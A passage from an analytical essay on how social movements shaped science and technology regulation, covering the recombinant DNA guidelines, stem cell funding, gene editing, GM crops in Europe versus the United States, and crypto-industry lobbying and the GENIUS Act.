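The city council imposed a three-month moratorium that summer. Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work, but Time's *Doomsday* describes an agreement by Harvard and MIT to stop only P3 research. The council also set up a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders, which met twice a week through the autumn. In early 1977 the city adopted the board's advice, allowing the research under the NIH rules but banning P4 work and creating its own biohazards committee. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that the city forbade experiments that NIH allowed.

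Cambridge's ordinance applied to companies as well as universities, and some companies came to like it. When the biotechnology firm Biogen planned a laboratory in 1980, its managers noted that neighbouring towns were uncertain but that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought". Biogen helped the city rewrite its rules, and accepted inspections and fees as long as the city would not reconsider its whole permit every year. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up when residents and aldermen objected. By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules. That number would probably be much smaller if local industry had not valued predictable rules.

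### The federal bills of 1977 and 1978

Senator Edward Kennedy thought the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. In 1977 he backed a bill to regulate recombinant DNA research, and members of the House introduced several others. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House subcommittee paper by Zimmerman, describes one as a two-year measure that would extend the safety requirements of the NIH guidelines to all public and private work. Johnson records that one bill in each chamber cleared committee but neither reached the floor.

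By then many of the scientists who had raised the alarm had changed their minds. A 1977 meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, led scientists to dismiss the idea that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a serious danger to health. The 1973 appeal that started the process had come from one of the Gordon conferences, a series of scientific meetings. In June 1977 another Gordon conference produced a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill with 137 signatures, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. The bill's opponents disagreed about local powers. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard's administrators lobbied for a clause that would override local rules such as Cambridge's. They withdrew their support for a House bill when an amendment weakened its language on federal standards. Other opponents refused to accept any such override.

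NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in January 1980, when it lowered the requirements for much of the work with the usual laboratory strain, which was the host in about 80% of studies. In July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. By then, Baltimore and a colleague had proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

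### Self-restraint or self-protection

Asilomar's admirers say the scientists noticed a danger before anyone was hurt, stopped their own work, and relaxed the rules only as evidence came in. Critics argue that the scientists excluded outsiders and awkward questions to avoid legislation.

The critics have some good evidence. Science for the People argued in an open letter to the conference that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Berg later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent and would have added to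 the discussion of them.

The agenda also left out the questions about human nature that had troubled people in the 1960s. The geneticist Hermann Muller had proposed cloning outstanding individuals, and Lederberg had speculated along similar lines. Brandt (2025) argues in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* that Asilomar narrowed this older debate to laboratory safety. The wider debate persisted in West Germany, where many people still discussed gene-splicing, cloning and embryo research together in the 1980s.

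However, scientists who only wanted to be left alone would not have asked a federal agency to write rules for them. The rules delayed their own experiments for several years, and NIH later added six non-biologists to its committee. Scientists could be sincerely worried about the hazard and also prefer to be regulated by the agency that funded them. It is less certain that the guidelines prevented a statute. They weakened the case for one, but they also gave its supporters a ready-made text to extend to industry. Congress might well have acted if the evidence of 1977 had been alarming.

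### Stem cells and a sympathetic president

Leon Kass was among those who wanted the wider discussion. He had talked with Berg about the new biology in 1970, and the next year he published a widely read essay on its social consequences. Thirty years later, during a dispute about embryonic stem cells, he became chairman of President Bush's new bioethics council.

Embryonic stem cells come from the inside of a week-old embryo. They can multiply indefinitely and turn into almost any tissue, which gave hope to people with diabetes and Parkinson's disease. Taking them destroys the embryo, so the research was unacceptable to anyone who believed that human life deserved protection from conception. Since 1996 Congress had attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to NIH's budget, banning federal spending on research in which embryos are destroyed. Lawyers in the Clinton administration concluded that the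 amendment did not cover research on cells that others had already extracted with private money. In 2000 NIH announced that it would accept applications to study cells from frozen embryos that fertility patients no longer needed, according to California Healthline's *Bush OKs Partial Federal Funding for Stem Cell Research*.

Anti-abortion groups, Catholic bishops and Pope John Paul II urged Bush to stop this. On 9 August 2001 he chose a compromise, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) explains. Federal money could pay for research on the more than 60 cell lines that already existed, because for those embryos "the life and death decision has already been made", but not for research on lines from newly destroyed embryos.

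The movement's influence is much clearer here than in most cases because NIH had already published a different plan, which makes it easy to say what would have happened without Bush's decision. That influence depended on an extremely close election, though, and the movement got less than it wanted. According to *Bush Blocks Stem Cell Funding That Would Destroy Embryos*, the National Right to Life Committee did not favour funding even for the existing lines, but it praised the president's commitment to protecting the embryos he could. The Catholic weekly *America* (2001) asked whether paying for research on the old lines condoned the destruction that had produced them, and thought Bush had no effective answer.

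### California's money and the 2009 reversal

Only about 21 of the promised lines were usable. Researchers who wanted others needed private money, and often separate laboratories to keep equipment bought with federal grants away from unapproved cells. In 2004 Douglas Melton of Harvard published 17 new lines made without federal funds. That November 59% of California's voters approved Proposition 71, which allowed the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over about ten years. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign. NIH was spending roughly $25 million a year on human embryonic stem cells at the time, so California had promised about ten times as much annually, though not all of it went to embryonic cells.

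Lawsuits by taxpayer and anti-abortion groups held up most of the bonds until 2007, so for most of the time the federal limit was in force, no other public funding on this scale was available. California's money then made the limit matter less. That money might not have existed without Bush's decision, because a campaign for $3 billion would have been hard to win if NIH had been paying for the research. The federal limit may therefore have led to more spending on the research its supporters opposed.

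Congress passed bills to widen the funding in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both. A movement can therefore keep a funding rule against majorities in both houses, but only while a sympathetic president is in office. President Barack Obama revoked the limit in March 2009, and NIH published new guidelines that July. NIH (2026) counted 503 approved stem cell lines.

The Dickey-Wicker amendment survived Obama's order, so NIH still may not pay for deriving new lines from embryos. Congress has kept the amendment, which reflects opposition to destroying embryos for research, in the budget for thirty years, while the presidential limit lasted less than eight.

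Policy then moved back towards the movement's position. In January 2026 NIH stopped approving new embryonic lines while it considered whether other cells could replace them. It gave scientific reasons, including that nobody had added a line since December 2023 and that support was growing for induced pluripotent cells, which scientists make from adult tissue. That month NIH also ended support for research with fetal tissue from elective abortions. The Associated Press reported that the first Trump administration had restricted this research and the Biden administration had lifted the restrictions. Only 77 projects had used fetal tissue in 2024. Bhattacharya, in *NIH Announces Shift Away from Human Fetal Tissue Research*, defended the change as a good use of public money. The main stem cell society objected to the pause on new lines, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Better alternatives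 have made these restrictions easier to adopt, but the timing suggests that the change of president mattered too.

### Genome editing and mirror life

Scientists have tried to repeat Asilomar for two newer techniques. In 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore cited it when they discouraged heritable changes to human embryos. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, responded in March 2019 by proposing that countries allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years.

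Most of the binding rules came from elsewhere. A Chinese court jailed He in 2019, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021, but China was reacting to a scandal and would probably have done so anyway. Since December 2015, a budget clause has stopped the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to implant edited embryos. In May 2025 an industry alliance and two scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium. Many of the alliance's members develop gene therapies for existing patients and could be hurt by a scandal over edited babies. A few months later an American start-up, Preventive, announced about $30 million for research on editing embryos. This was legal because NIH's refusal to fund such research does not bind private investors. By 2026 the two calls had kept up professional disapproval but had not produced the international commitment that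 the 2019 group wanted.

The other campaign concerns mirror life. The proteins and DNA of every known organism are built from molecules of one handedness, and a mirror bacterium would be built from their mirror images. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create one and that funders should not pay for attempts. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped.

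By the start of 2026 the campaign had produced several international conferences but no national law written for mirror organisms. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but that is little evidence that the campaign worked, since the 38 scientists thought it was probably at least ten years away. Funders have a better chance of enforcing this rule than the one on edited babies, though, because building a mirror cell would need years of costly basic research with no obvious customer. The hardest part may be deciding which research to restrict, because chemists want to keep making mirror-image molecules as drugs.

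### What funding conditions can and cannot do

The institutions view explains the recombinant DNA case best. The scientists' letter became a rule because NIH could withhold money and had its own reasons to act, and the rule loosened when expert opinion changed. Stem cell policy followed elections more than expert opinion, which fits the persuasion view better, although the movement mainly needed to persuade the president. People with strong convictions can therefore get rules made without a statute, as long as researchers cannot easily find another funder. Most biologists had no other funder in 1976, but by 2007 stem cell researchers had California's money, and embryo-editing companies now have investors. Neither case covers modified crops, whose opponents had to fight companies selling a product.

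Kennedy's office files for late 1977 could change this account of recombinant DNA. If they show that he gave up on legislation because he thought the NIH guidelines were good enough, the scientists did prevent a statute, whether or not they meant to. If he gave up because he no longer feared the bacteria, the evidence about their safety mattered more than the guidelines. For stem cells, the White House drafts from the summer of 2001 might show whether Bush ever seriously considered keeping the Clinton plan.

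## Genetically modified crops: opposition that won in Europe and not in the United States

Companies that sold genetically modified crops did not depend on NIH grants, so campaigners against those crops had to defeat an industry with a product on the market. Most experts also disagreed with the campaigners. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects that it had funded and concluded that modified crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. The campaigners won in Europe anyway, but not in the United States. The dispute is over whether the European movement beat the industry and the experts by itself or had help that the American movement lacked.

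A genetically modified crop usually carries a gene inserted from another species. Most of these crops survive a weedkiller that would normally kill them or produce an insecticide from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). American farmers began planting them widely in 1996 and now use them for more than 90% of the country's corn, cotton and soybeans, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*. Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025) estimates that American farmers planted 75.4 million hectares of modified crops in 2024, while ISAAA (2026), a group that promotes the technology, estimates 79.9 million.

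The European Union lets farmers grow only one modified crop, a Bt maize called MON810. In *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Guerrero (2025) expected Spain to plant almost 70,000 hectares of it in 2025, about 95% of the EU total. The United States plants about a thousand times as much land with modified crops. Yet companies offered much the same seeds in Europe and the United States, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against them in both places.

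### Rifkin's lawsuits and the 1986 framework

The movement began in the United States, as the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro point out in *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (2006). Its best-known early figure was the writer Jeremy Rifkin. In September 1983 his Foundation on Economic Trends and several allies sued to stop what would have been the first release of genetically engineered organisms into the open. Two Berkeley scientists planned to treat plots of potatoes, tomatoes and beans with altered bacteria that would protect the plants from frost. The National Institutes of Health had banned such releases in 1976, but two years later it allowed its director to make exceptions, and the director approved this one in June 1983.

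Rifkin's side relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. A judge stopped the experiment in May 1984, about a week before its planned start. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit kept that order in place until NIH had properly assessed the risks, but lifted a wider ban on NIH approvals.

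The victory was narrow because the act requires an agency to study a risk but not to avoid it. ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) summarises a ruling that upheld an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permit to test altered bacteria. Scientists carried out the frost tests in California in 1987. Rifkin's foundation lost again over NIH's revised guidelines, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989).

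The Reagan administration set up a working group to write a general biotechnology policy in the spring of 1984, a few months after Rifkin sued and a House subcommittee called for a moratorium on releases. The critics may well have led the administration to act sooner, but they did not get the policy they wanted. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. It assigned food to the Food and Drug Administration, plants to the Department of Agriculture, and microbial pesticides to the EPA. It aimed to regulate products mainly by their use, however they were made, and to avoid "impeding the growth of an infant industry".

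The framework needed no new statute, so Congress never had to vote on whether to allow modified crops. By the time the crops reached shops, the agencies had been working under the framework for a decade.

American campaigners later turned to labelling. Vermont's law requiring labels on modified food took effect in July 2016, and Congress soon replaced it with a national standard. Food manufacturers had lobbied for one national rule instead of fifty state ones. The 2018 rule let companies put the information behind a QR code and exempted highly refined ingredients in which tests could not detect modified DNA. In October 2025 a federal appeals court rejected both provisions. Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025) explains that the old rule would stay in effect until the lower court issued its orders and the department wrote new rules. By the time campaigners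 won a disclosure law, modified ingredients had been in most American processed food for years.

### How Europe closed its market

In 1990 the European Community made the opposite choice and adopted a special approval procedure for anything produced by genetic engineering. A company applied in one member state, and if another state objected, all of them voted on the application. This gave opponents many places to object, though few did so at first.

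In March 1996 British ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, after officials had said for years that beef was safe. That autumn the first American shipments of modified soy arrived, mixed with ordinary soy. Many processed foods contain soy, so shoppers could not easily avoid the modified kind.

British activists had opposed genetic engineering since the 1980s. From late 1996, mass-membership groups took the campaign to consumers, including Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace and the Soil Association, which represents organic farming. They warned of "genetic pollution" and "Frankenfoods", and attacked Monsanto, the American company that made the modified soy. According to surveys collected in Mohorčich's *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (2018), opposition to modified food rose between 1996 and 1999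 from 33% to just over half in Britain, and from 46% to 65% in France. The share of American consumers who said modification for insect resistance would put them off a food rose only from 23% to 27% between 1997 and 1999.

The supermarkets gave way first. In 1998 Iceland, a fairly small British chain, announced that it would stop using modified ingredients in its own-brand food. Mohorčich, drawing on Schurman and Munro's work, describes how the decision travelled back along the supply chain:

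1. Other supermarkets feared losing customers to Iceland and made the same promise. Soon almost every large chain and food manufacturer in Western Europe had done so.
2. Retailers told processors to find ordinary ingredients, which other suppliers could already provide.
3. Farmers abroad who sold to Europe avoided modified seed in case buyers refused their harvest.
4. Seed companies had fewer customers and cut back their development of new varieties.

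EU approvals of genetically modified crops stopped in 1998. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg were already wary of the technology and kept asking for more data on each application. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth helped their officials find critical papers and scientists. An activist told Schurman and Munro that the companies' applications were thin on detail because they expected no trouble. In June 1999, France, which had supported the technology as recently as 1997, and four other governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. This moratorium is called de facto because no law imposed it.

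The EU adopted stricter rules in 2001 and 2003. A 2001 directive on releasing modified organisms into the environment required a risk assessment for each crop, limited approvals to ten years and made companies monitor the environmental effects. Two 2003 regulations on food and feed required a label on any food made from modified crops, even refined oil with no detectable modified DNA, unless the modified material was accidental and below 0.9% of the ingredient. Suppliers also had to pass on records so that officials could trace modified ingredients. Meat and milk from animals that ate modified feed needed no label. In May 2004 the Commission ended the moratorium by approving a modified sweetcorn for import.

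The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about the EU's moratorium on approving modified crops. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had caused "undue delay" in handling applications, and that six member countries had banned approved crops without adequate risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe. By the time of the ruling, new EU laws had replaced the moratorium, and they stayed in place because the complainants had not challenged them.

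It also made little difference to what farmers planted. Monsanto announced in 2013 that it would seek no new approvals for growing modified crops in the EU, according to ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013). In 2015 the EU allowed member states to ban cultivation even of approved crops, and Guerrero lists only nine that did not do so. Modified crops covered 136,338 hectares in the EU in 2016 and fewer than 100,000 by 2022, according to Noisette's *Europe* (2022), written for a French watchdog critical of the technology.

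### The precautionary principle

European governments justified their caution with the precautionary principle, a guide to handling possible harms before the science is settled. Under its weak form, uncertainty is not an excuse for doing nothing. Governments agreed in the Rio Declaration of 1992 that where there were threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full certainty should not delay cost-effective measures. A government can follow this version and still weigh costs or decide that a risk is too small to act on.

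The strong form of the precautionary principle requires whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe, rather than requiring the public to show that it is dangerous. Scientists, lawyers and activists endorsed this rule at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin. The strictest readings would forbid anything that its promoters could not prove harmless.

The Cartagena Protocol, which governments adopted in 2000, applied the precautionary principle to trade in living modified organisms such as seeds. It lets a country refuse an import because the science is uncertain. The EU joined but the United States did not, so the WTO panel declined to apply the protocol to their dispute. Also in 2000, the European Commission published its own guidance, which asked that precautionary measures be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and change as evidence arrives. The EU's formal doctrine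 is therefore closer to the Rio Declaration than to the Wingspread Statement, although the EU puts much of the burden of proof on companies by requiring them to obtain approval before sale.

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, made the best-known objection, arguing that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because refusing a technology also carries risks. Banning an insect-resistant crop might lead to more insecticide spraying, which nobody can prove harmless either. The principle then forbids both growing the crop and banning it. People avoid this contradiction only by ignoring some of the risks, usually those of familiar practices.

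Defenders of precaution reply that wrongly refusing a crop can be easier to reverse than wrongly approving one. A government can approve a crop next year that it refused this year, but it may be unable to recall a gene that has spread to wild plants. This is a good argument for caution where a gene could spread and do damage. It is weaker where delay also does permanent harm, for instance if a child goes blind because a crop that could have prevented it was delayed.

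The precautionary principle probably influenced the wording of the European laws more than the decision to stop approvals. It had been part of EU environmental policy since 1993, but the EU went on approving modified crops until 1998, so some other change must have led it to stop.

### Three explanations for the difference

In *Targeting capital* (2009), Schurman and Munro describe the British and American movements as similar, but find that the British one effectively closed its country's market for modified food while the American one had a negligible effect. They look for the reason in the industries that each movement faced. Their comparison counts against the simplest explanation, that the European movement was stronger, with more members and more success in persuading the public. Mohorčich cites research by George Gaskell that found that opposition rose with the amount of press coverage,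 whether or not the coverage was hostile. If so, campaigners needed only to keep the subject in the news to increase opposition.

Schurman had already made this case for Western Europe as a whole in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (2004). A few large British chains competed partly on the quality of their food, so each feared a rival that could advertise itself as safer. They also sold far more food under their own names than American chains did, so a shopper who disliked an ingredient would blame the supermarket, which could order a new recipe. American supermarkets mostly sold other companies' brands and tended to side with food manufacturers and the biotechnology industry against demands for labels.

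| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarkets in the 1990s | About 24,600 | About 6,500 |
| Four largest chains' share of grocery sales | 27% | Over 70%, or 45% on another count |
| Own brands' share of packaged groceries by value, 1992 | 18% | 33% |

The 27% and 70% concentration figures come from *Reading Summaries (9)*, a blog digest of the 2009 article, and need some caution. A paper by Geoffrey Owen gives British market shares for June 2001 that add up to only about 45% for the top four, though the two sources may define the market differently. British chains were more concentrated on either count, but perhaps much less so than the 70% figure implies.

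Events within the United States support Schurman and Munro better than the national averages do. American activists won where a buyer had a famous name to protect or foreign customers to lose. Chain restaurants worried about campaigns against their french fries, and farmers stopped growing modified potatoes. Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz dropped modified ingredients in 1999. Monsanto shelved a modified wheat after foreign buyers threatened to buy their wheat elsewhere. The crops that succeeded went mostly into animal feed, cotton and processed ingredients that few shoppers noticed. Europe also accepts modified crops in animal feed. Its farmers still import huge quantities of modified soy, and meat from animals that eat it carries no label saying so.

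The remaining explanation combines the food scare with political institutions. BSE made British shoppers less willing to trust official assurances, but it cannot have been enough on its own to explain the opposition. Through the summer of 1996, months after the BSE announcement, tomato paste labelled "genetically altered" outsold its competitors in Britain. Zeneca, the company behind it, had courted journalists and sold the paste as a novelty. People may have objected less to genetic engineering than to having no choice about modified soy. The countries that first stalled approvals also had hardly any BSE in their herds.

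The EU's approval procedure let a national government such as Denmark's or Austria's delay a crop for the whole EU, whereas American states had no comparable power over federal agencies. The supermarkets' withdrawal of genetically modified food doesn't explain the stalled approvals, because Austria and other governments were already objecting before the supermarket chain Iceland acted. Nor did the approval procedure force the supermarkets to act, since the food they removed was legal. European campaigners therefore had two separate ways to win, neither of which was available to American campaigners on the same scale.

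A fight over patents in the 1990s shows how much the opposition's success depended on its target. In 1995 campaigners persuaded the European Parliament to reject, by 240 votes to 188, a directive that would have made it easier to patent genes and living things. Two years later Parliament approved a revised version with some concessions, which both sides regarded as a victory for the industry. Drug companies badly wanted the directive, the public has always been friendlier to medical biotechnology than to modified food, and supermarkets had no reason to object.

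### Golden rice and the cost of refusal

Critics of the movement say that it made food more expensive, kept useful crops from poor farmers, and let the large companies it disliked dominate the industry. The last charge has some support. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, put the cost of meeting the 2001 and 2003 rules at several tens of millions of euros for each product, which few firms other than multinationals can afford. Mohorčich notes that European opinion also influenced poor countries that exported food, which feared losing European buyers if they grew modified crops.

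Golden rice is the hardest case for the campaigners, because its inventors did not design it for profit. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced it in 2000, after adding genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life since 2002 because of the delay in introducing the rice. In 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates urged Greenpeace to end its opposition.

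Greenpeace replied that nobody had blocked a finished product. The first version of golden rice made too little beta-carotene to be very useful, and a far richer one appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to move the trait into local varieties without losing yield. The anthropologists Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these problems had delayed the rice more than activists had. Campaigners also say that supplements and better diets already work. In the Philippines, vitamin A deficiency among young children fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without golden rice.

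The reply is fairly convincing for the first fifteen years, and it suggests that the figure of 1.4 million overstates the activists' effect, although strict rules probably added to the delay. It is not convincing for the years since. The Philippines approved commercial growing of the rice in 2021. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals relied on the precautionary principle to revoke the permit, in a case that Greenpeace and a farmers' group had brought. The rice had already passed the government's safety review, so the campaigners are directly responsible for that delay.

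### The 2026 law on gene editing

Europe's rules have lasted for more than twenty years, but the EU has now made a large exception to them. Newer methods such as CRISPR can change a plant's own genes at a chosen point without leaving foreign DNA. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that plants made this way still fell under the 2001 directive. The Commission proposed separate rules for them in 2023, and on 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation on "new genomic techniques". The European Commission states that the regulation took effect on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and that the old rules cover these plants until then.

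According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, category 1 covers plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, the plants are exempt from the rules on modified organisms, including food labelling. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which still need risk assessment and authorisation. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or make insecticides cannot enter category 1. Those two traits dominate American fields, so the campaigners kept restrictions on the kind of crop they had fought hardest.

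They lost much of the rest. Regnault-Roger and colleagues report that 92% of recorded edits are small changes that switch a gene off, and many of these should qualify for category 1. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Thirty organisations from across the food supply chain welcomed the vote, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Much of the food industry was on the same side this time, whereas in the late 1990s supermarkets and manufacturers had abandoned the seed companies.

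### A movement that divided its opponents

A movement can therefore win against seed companies and most experts, and keep much of what it won for a generation. The persuasion view explains part of this, because campaigners moved public opinion and converted governments that had supported the technology. The institutions view explains why a few governments could stop approvals for everyone, but not why those governments went against most expert advice. The interests view explains the supermarkets' role if they count as an industry ally that the campaigners created. Iceland and rival supermarkets did not object to modified soy until activists turned their customers against it. Persuasion working through retailers' interests fits the evidence best, and the approval procedure made the result harder to reverse.

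Internal papers from 1997 and 1998 at the supermarket Iceland and the larger British chains would help show how much credit the campaigners deserve. They deserve less if managers were planning to drop modified ingredients as a selling point before customers complained. The national files behind the early objections to approvals would show whether officials in Vienna and Copenhagen already intended to refuse the crops before Greenpeace sent them any papers. Further evidence will come after July 2028, when European supermarkets decide whether to sell gene-edited food that needs no label.

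## Crypto-assets: from an anti-state idea to an industry with lobbyists

The cypherpunks' plan for electronic cash created its own industry, whereas European campaigners against modified food had to find one that would take their side. Bitcoin was meant to let people pay one another without a bank or a government. In the 2026 American elections, companies that trade Bitcoin and its imitators spent more than $170 million through super PACs, which may spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. The companies mainly wanted a federal law that would regulate their business on friendly terms. The dispute is over whether they are carrying the cypherpunks' demands into law or have kept only the vocabulary.

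### A payment system without a bank

The cypherpunks wanted electronic cash because encrypted messages do little to keep two traders anonymous if they pay through a bank that knows them both. Timothy May's forecast of untraceable trade depended on such cash, and Eric Hughes wrote that privacy required anonymous transaction systems.

Anyone can copy a digital file, so a dishonest buyer could spend the same digital coin twice. In the 1980s the American cryptographer David Chaum worked out how to make electronic payments anonymous, but his company, DigiCash, still relied on a bank to check that nobody had already spent a coin. DigiCash went bankrupt in 1998. E-gold, a private currency backed by gold, lasted until American prosecutors charged its operators in 2007. Both systems depended on a central operator, so they could fail if the operator went bankrupt or was prosecuted.

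Satoshi Nakamoto's 2008 paper replaced the operator with a public ledger that thousands of computers keep at once:

1. Each owner holds a private key. A payment is a message, signed with that key, that transfers coins to somebody else's address.
2. The payer sends the message to the network, where each computer checks the signature and checks that the coins are unspent.
3. Some of the computers, called miners, gather recent payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle that takes the whole network about ten minutes. The winner adds the block to the ledger and receives new coins.
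4. Each block contains a digest of the one before it. To alter an old payment, a cheat would have to solve that block's puzzle again and every later one too, faster than all the honest miners together.

Bitcoin is safe as long as honest miners control most of the computing power. No company keeps the ledger, so there is no one a government can order to block a payment. The software also limits the supply to 21 million coins, so no central bank decides how many to issue. On a cryptography mailing list in November 2008, Nakamoto wrote that governments are good at shutting down centrally controlled networks, and called Bitcoin "very attractive to the libertarian viewpoint if we can explain it properly".

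Bitcoin suited Hughes's distrust of institutions, but it gave up some of the privacy he wanted. Although its ledger shows addresses instead of names, anyone can see every payment, and an investigator who links one address to a person can often trace years of payments.

### How the intermediaries came back

The Bitcoin network doesn't handle dollars, so the easiest way for a newcomer to get coins is to buy them from an exchange that accepts bank transfers. Most people also dislike holding coins themselves, since an owner who loses a private key loses the coins for good and nobody can reverse a mistaken payment. They leave their coins with the exchange and have to trust it. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo company that handled most of the world's Bitcoin trading in 2013, collapsed in February 2014 after losing about 850,000 coins, of which it later found about 200,000.

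An exchange has offices, staff and a bank account, so a government can put pressure on it, as a French court could with Yahoo. In March 2013 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, explained how existing law applied to virtual currency. People who used it to buy things for themselves had no new duties. A business that exchanged it for customers was a money transmitter, and had to register, keep records and report suspicious transactions. This left Bitcoin's software unregulated but covered exchanges, the easiest way to buy and sell bitcoin.

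This result partly fits the builders' view. No government has managed to shut Bitcoin down, and mining continued in China after the authorities banned it in 2021. But Bitcoin gained legal acceptance through regulation of the companies around it, and those companies grew. In January 2024, after losing in court, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, allowed funds that hold bitcoin to trade on stock exchanges. An American saver can now own bitcoin through a fund run by BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, while Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, holds the keys.

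### Orange groves and tokens

Thousands of other tokens followed Bitcoin, and many start-ups sold them to raise money. If a token is a security, like a share, its seller must register it with the SEC and publish detailed accounts. American courts decide whether it is one using a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, about a Florida firm that sold strips of an orange grove along with a contract to tend the trees. The Court ruled that the buyers had bought securities because they had put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's efforts.

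Bitcoin falls outside the Howey test for securities because it has no manager on whose efforts buyers depend. A token whose founders promise to build a network looks much more like the orange grove investments that the Supreme Court ruled were securities in the Howey case. The SEC applied this reasoning in a 2017 report on the DAO, an investment fund run by software, and then sued a series of token issuers. Because a company might escape securities law by showing that its network was "decentralised", the cypherpunks' ideal became commercially valuable and companies had a reason to use the word loosely.

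Judges disagreed about which token sales securities law covered. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres held that Ripple, the company behind the token XRP, had broken the law when it sold tokens directly to institutions but not when it sold them to anonymous buyers on exchanges. Later that month another judge in the same courthouse rejected that distinction. The SEC had sued Coinbase in June for allegedly running an unregistered securities exchange. Fairshake, the industry's main super PAC, started the same year. Its largest donors were Coinbase and Ripple, both of which the SEC was suing, and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose co-founder wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The order of events suggests that enforcement, more than ideology, brought the industry into electoral politics.

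The European Commission proposed a general crypto law in 2020, a year after Facebook alarmed finance ministers with Libra, its plan for a private global currency. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires exchanges and other crypto companies to get authorisation in one member state, after which they can operate throughout the EU. Trading platforms may not list tokens with built-in anonymity unless they can identify the holders. The regulation exempts services that run without an intermediary, a small concession to the original anti-state idea. Europe thus got a full set of rules without anything like Fairshake, so the industry's spending in America is better seen as an attempt to shape the rules than as the reason for having them.

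### What the GENIUS Act requires

The American industry's largest success in Congress was the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the dollar. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122, and President Trump signed it in July 2025. The law takes full effect no later than January 2027, and its requirements are close to the opposite of what the movement's texts proposed.

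| | What the movement's texts proposed | What the GENIUS Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the money | Nobody; software issues it on a fixed schedule | A licensed company |
| What stands behind it | The network's computing power | A dollar in cash, deposits, short-term government debt or similar assets for each token |
| Identity | People reveal their names only when they choose to | Issuers must identify their customers and report suspicious activity |
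| Who can stop a payment | Nobody | The issuer, which must be able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens on a lawful order |
| Who checks the books | Anyone with a copy of the ledger | An accounting firm, every month |

One provision of the act, drawn from the older anti-state tradition, exempts direct transfers between individuals and the use of wallets whose owners hold their own keys. This protects less than it seems to, because a stablecoin's issuer can freeze the token even in a private wallet. Circle and Tether, the two largest issuers, were freezing tokens long before Congress required it.

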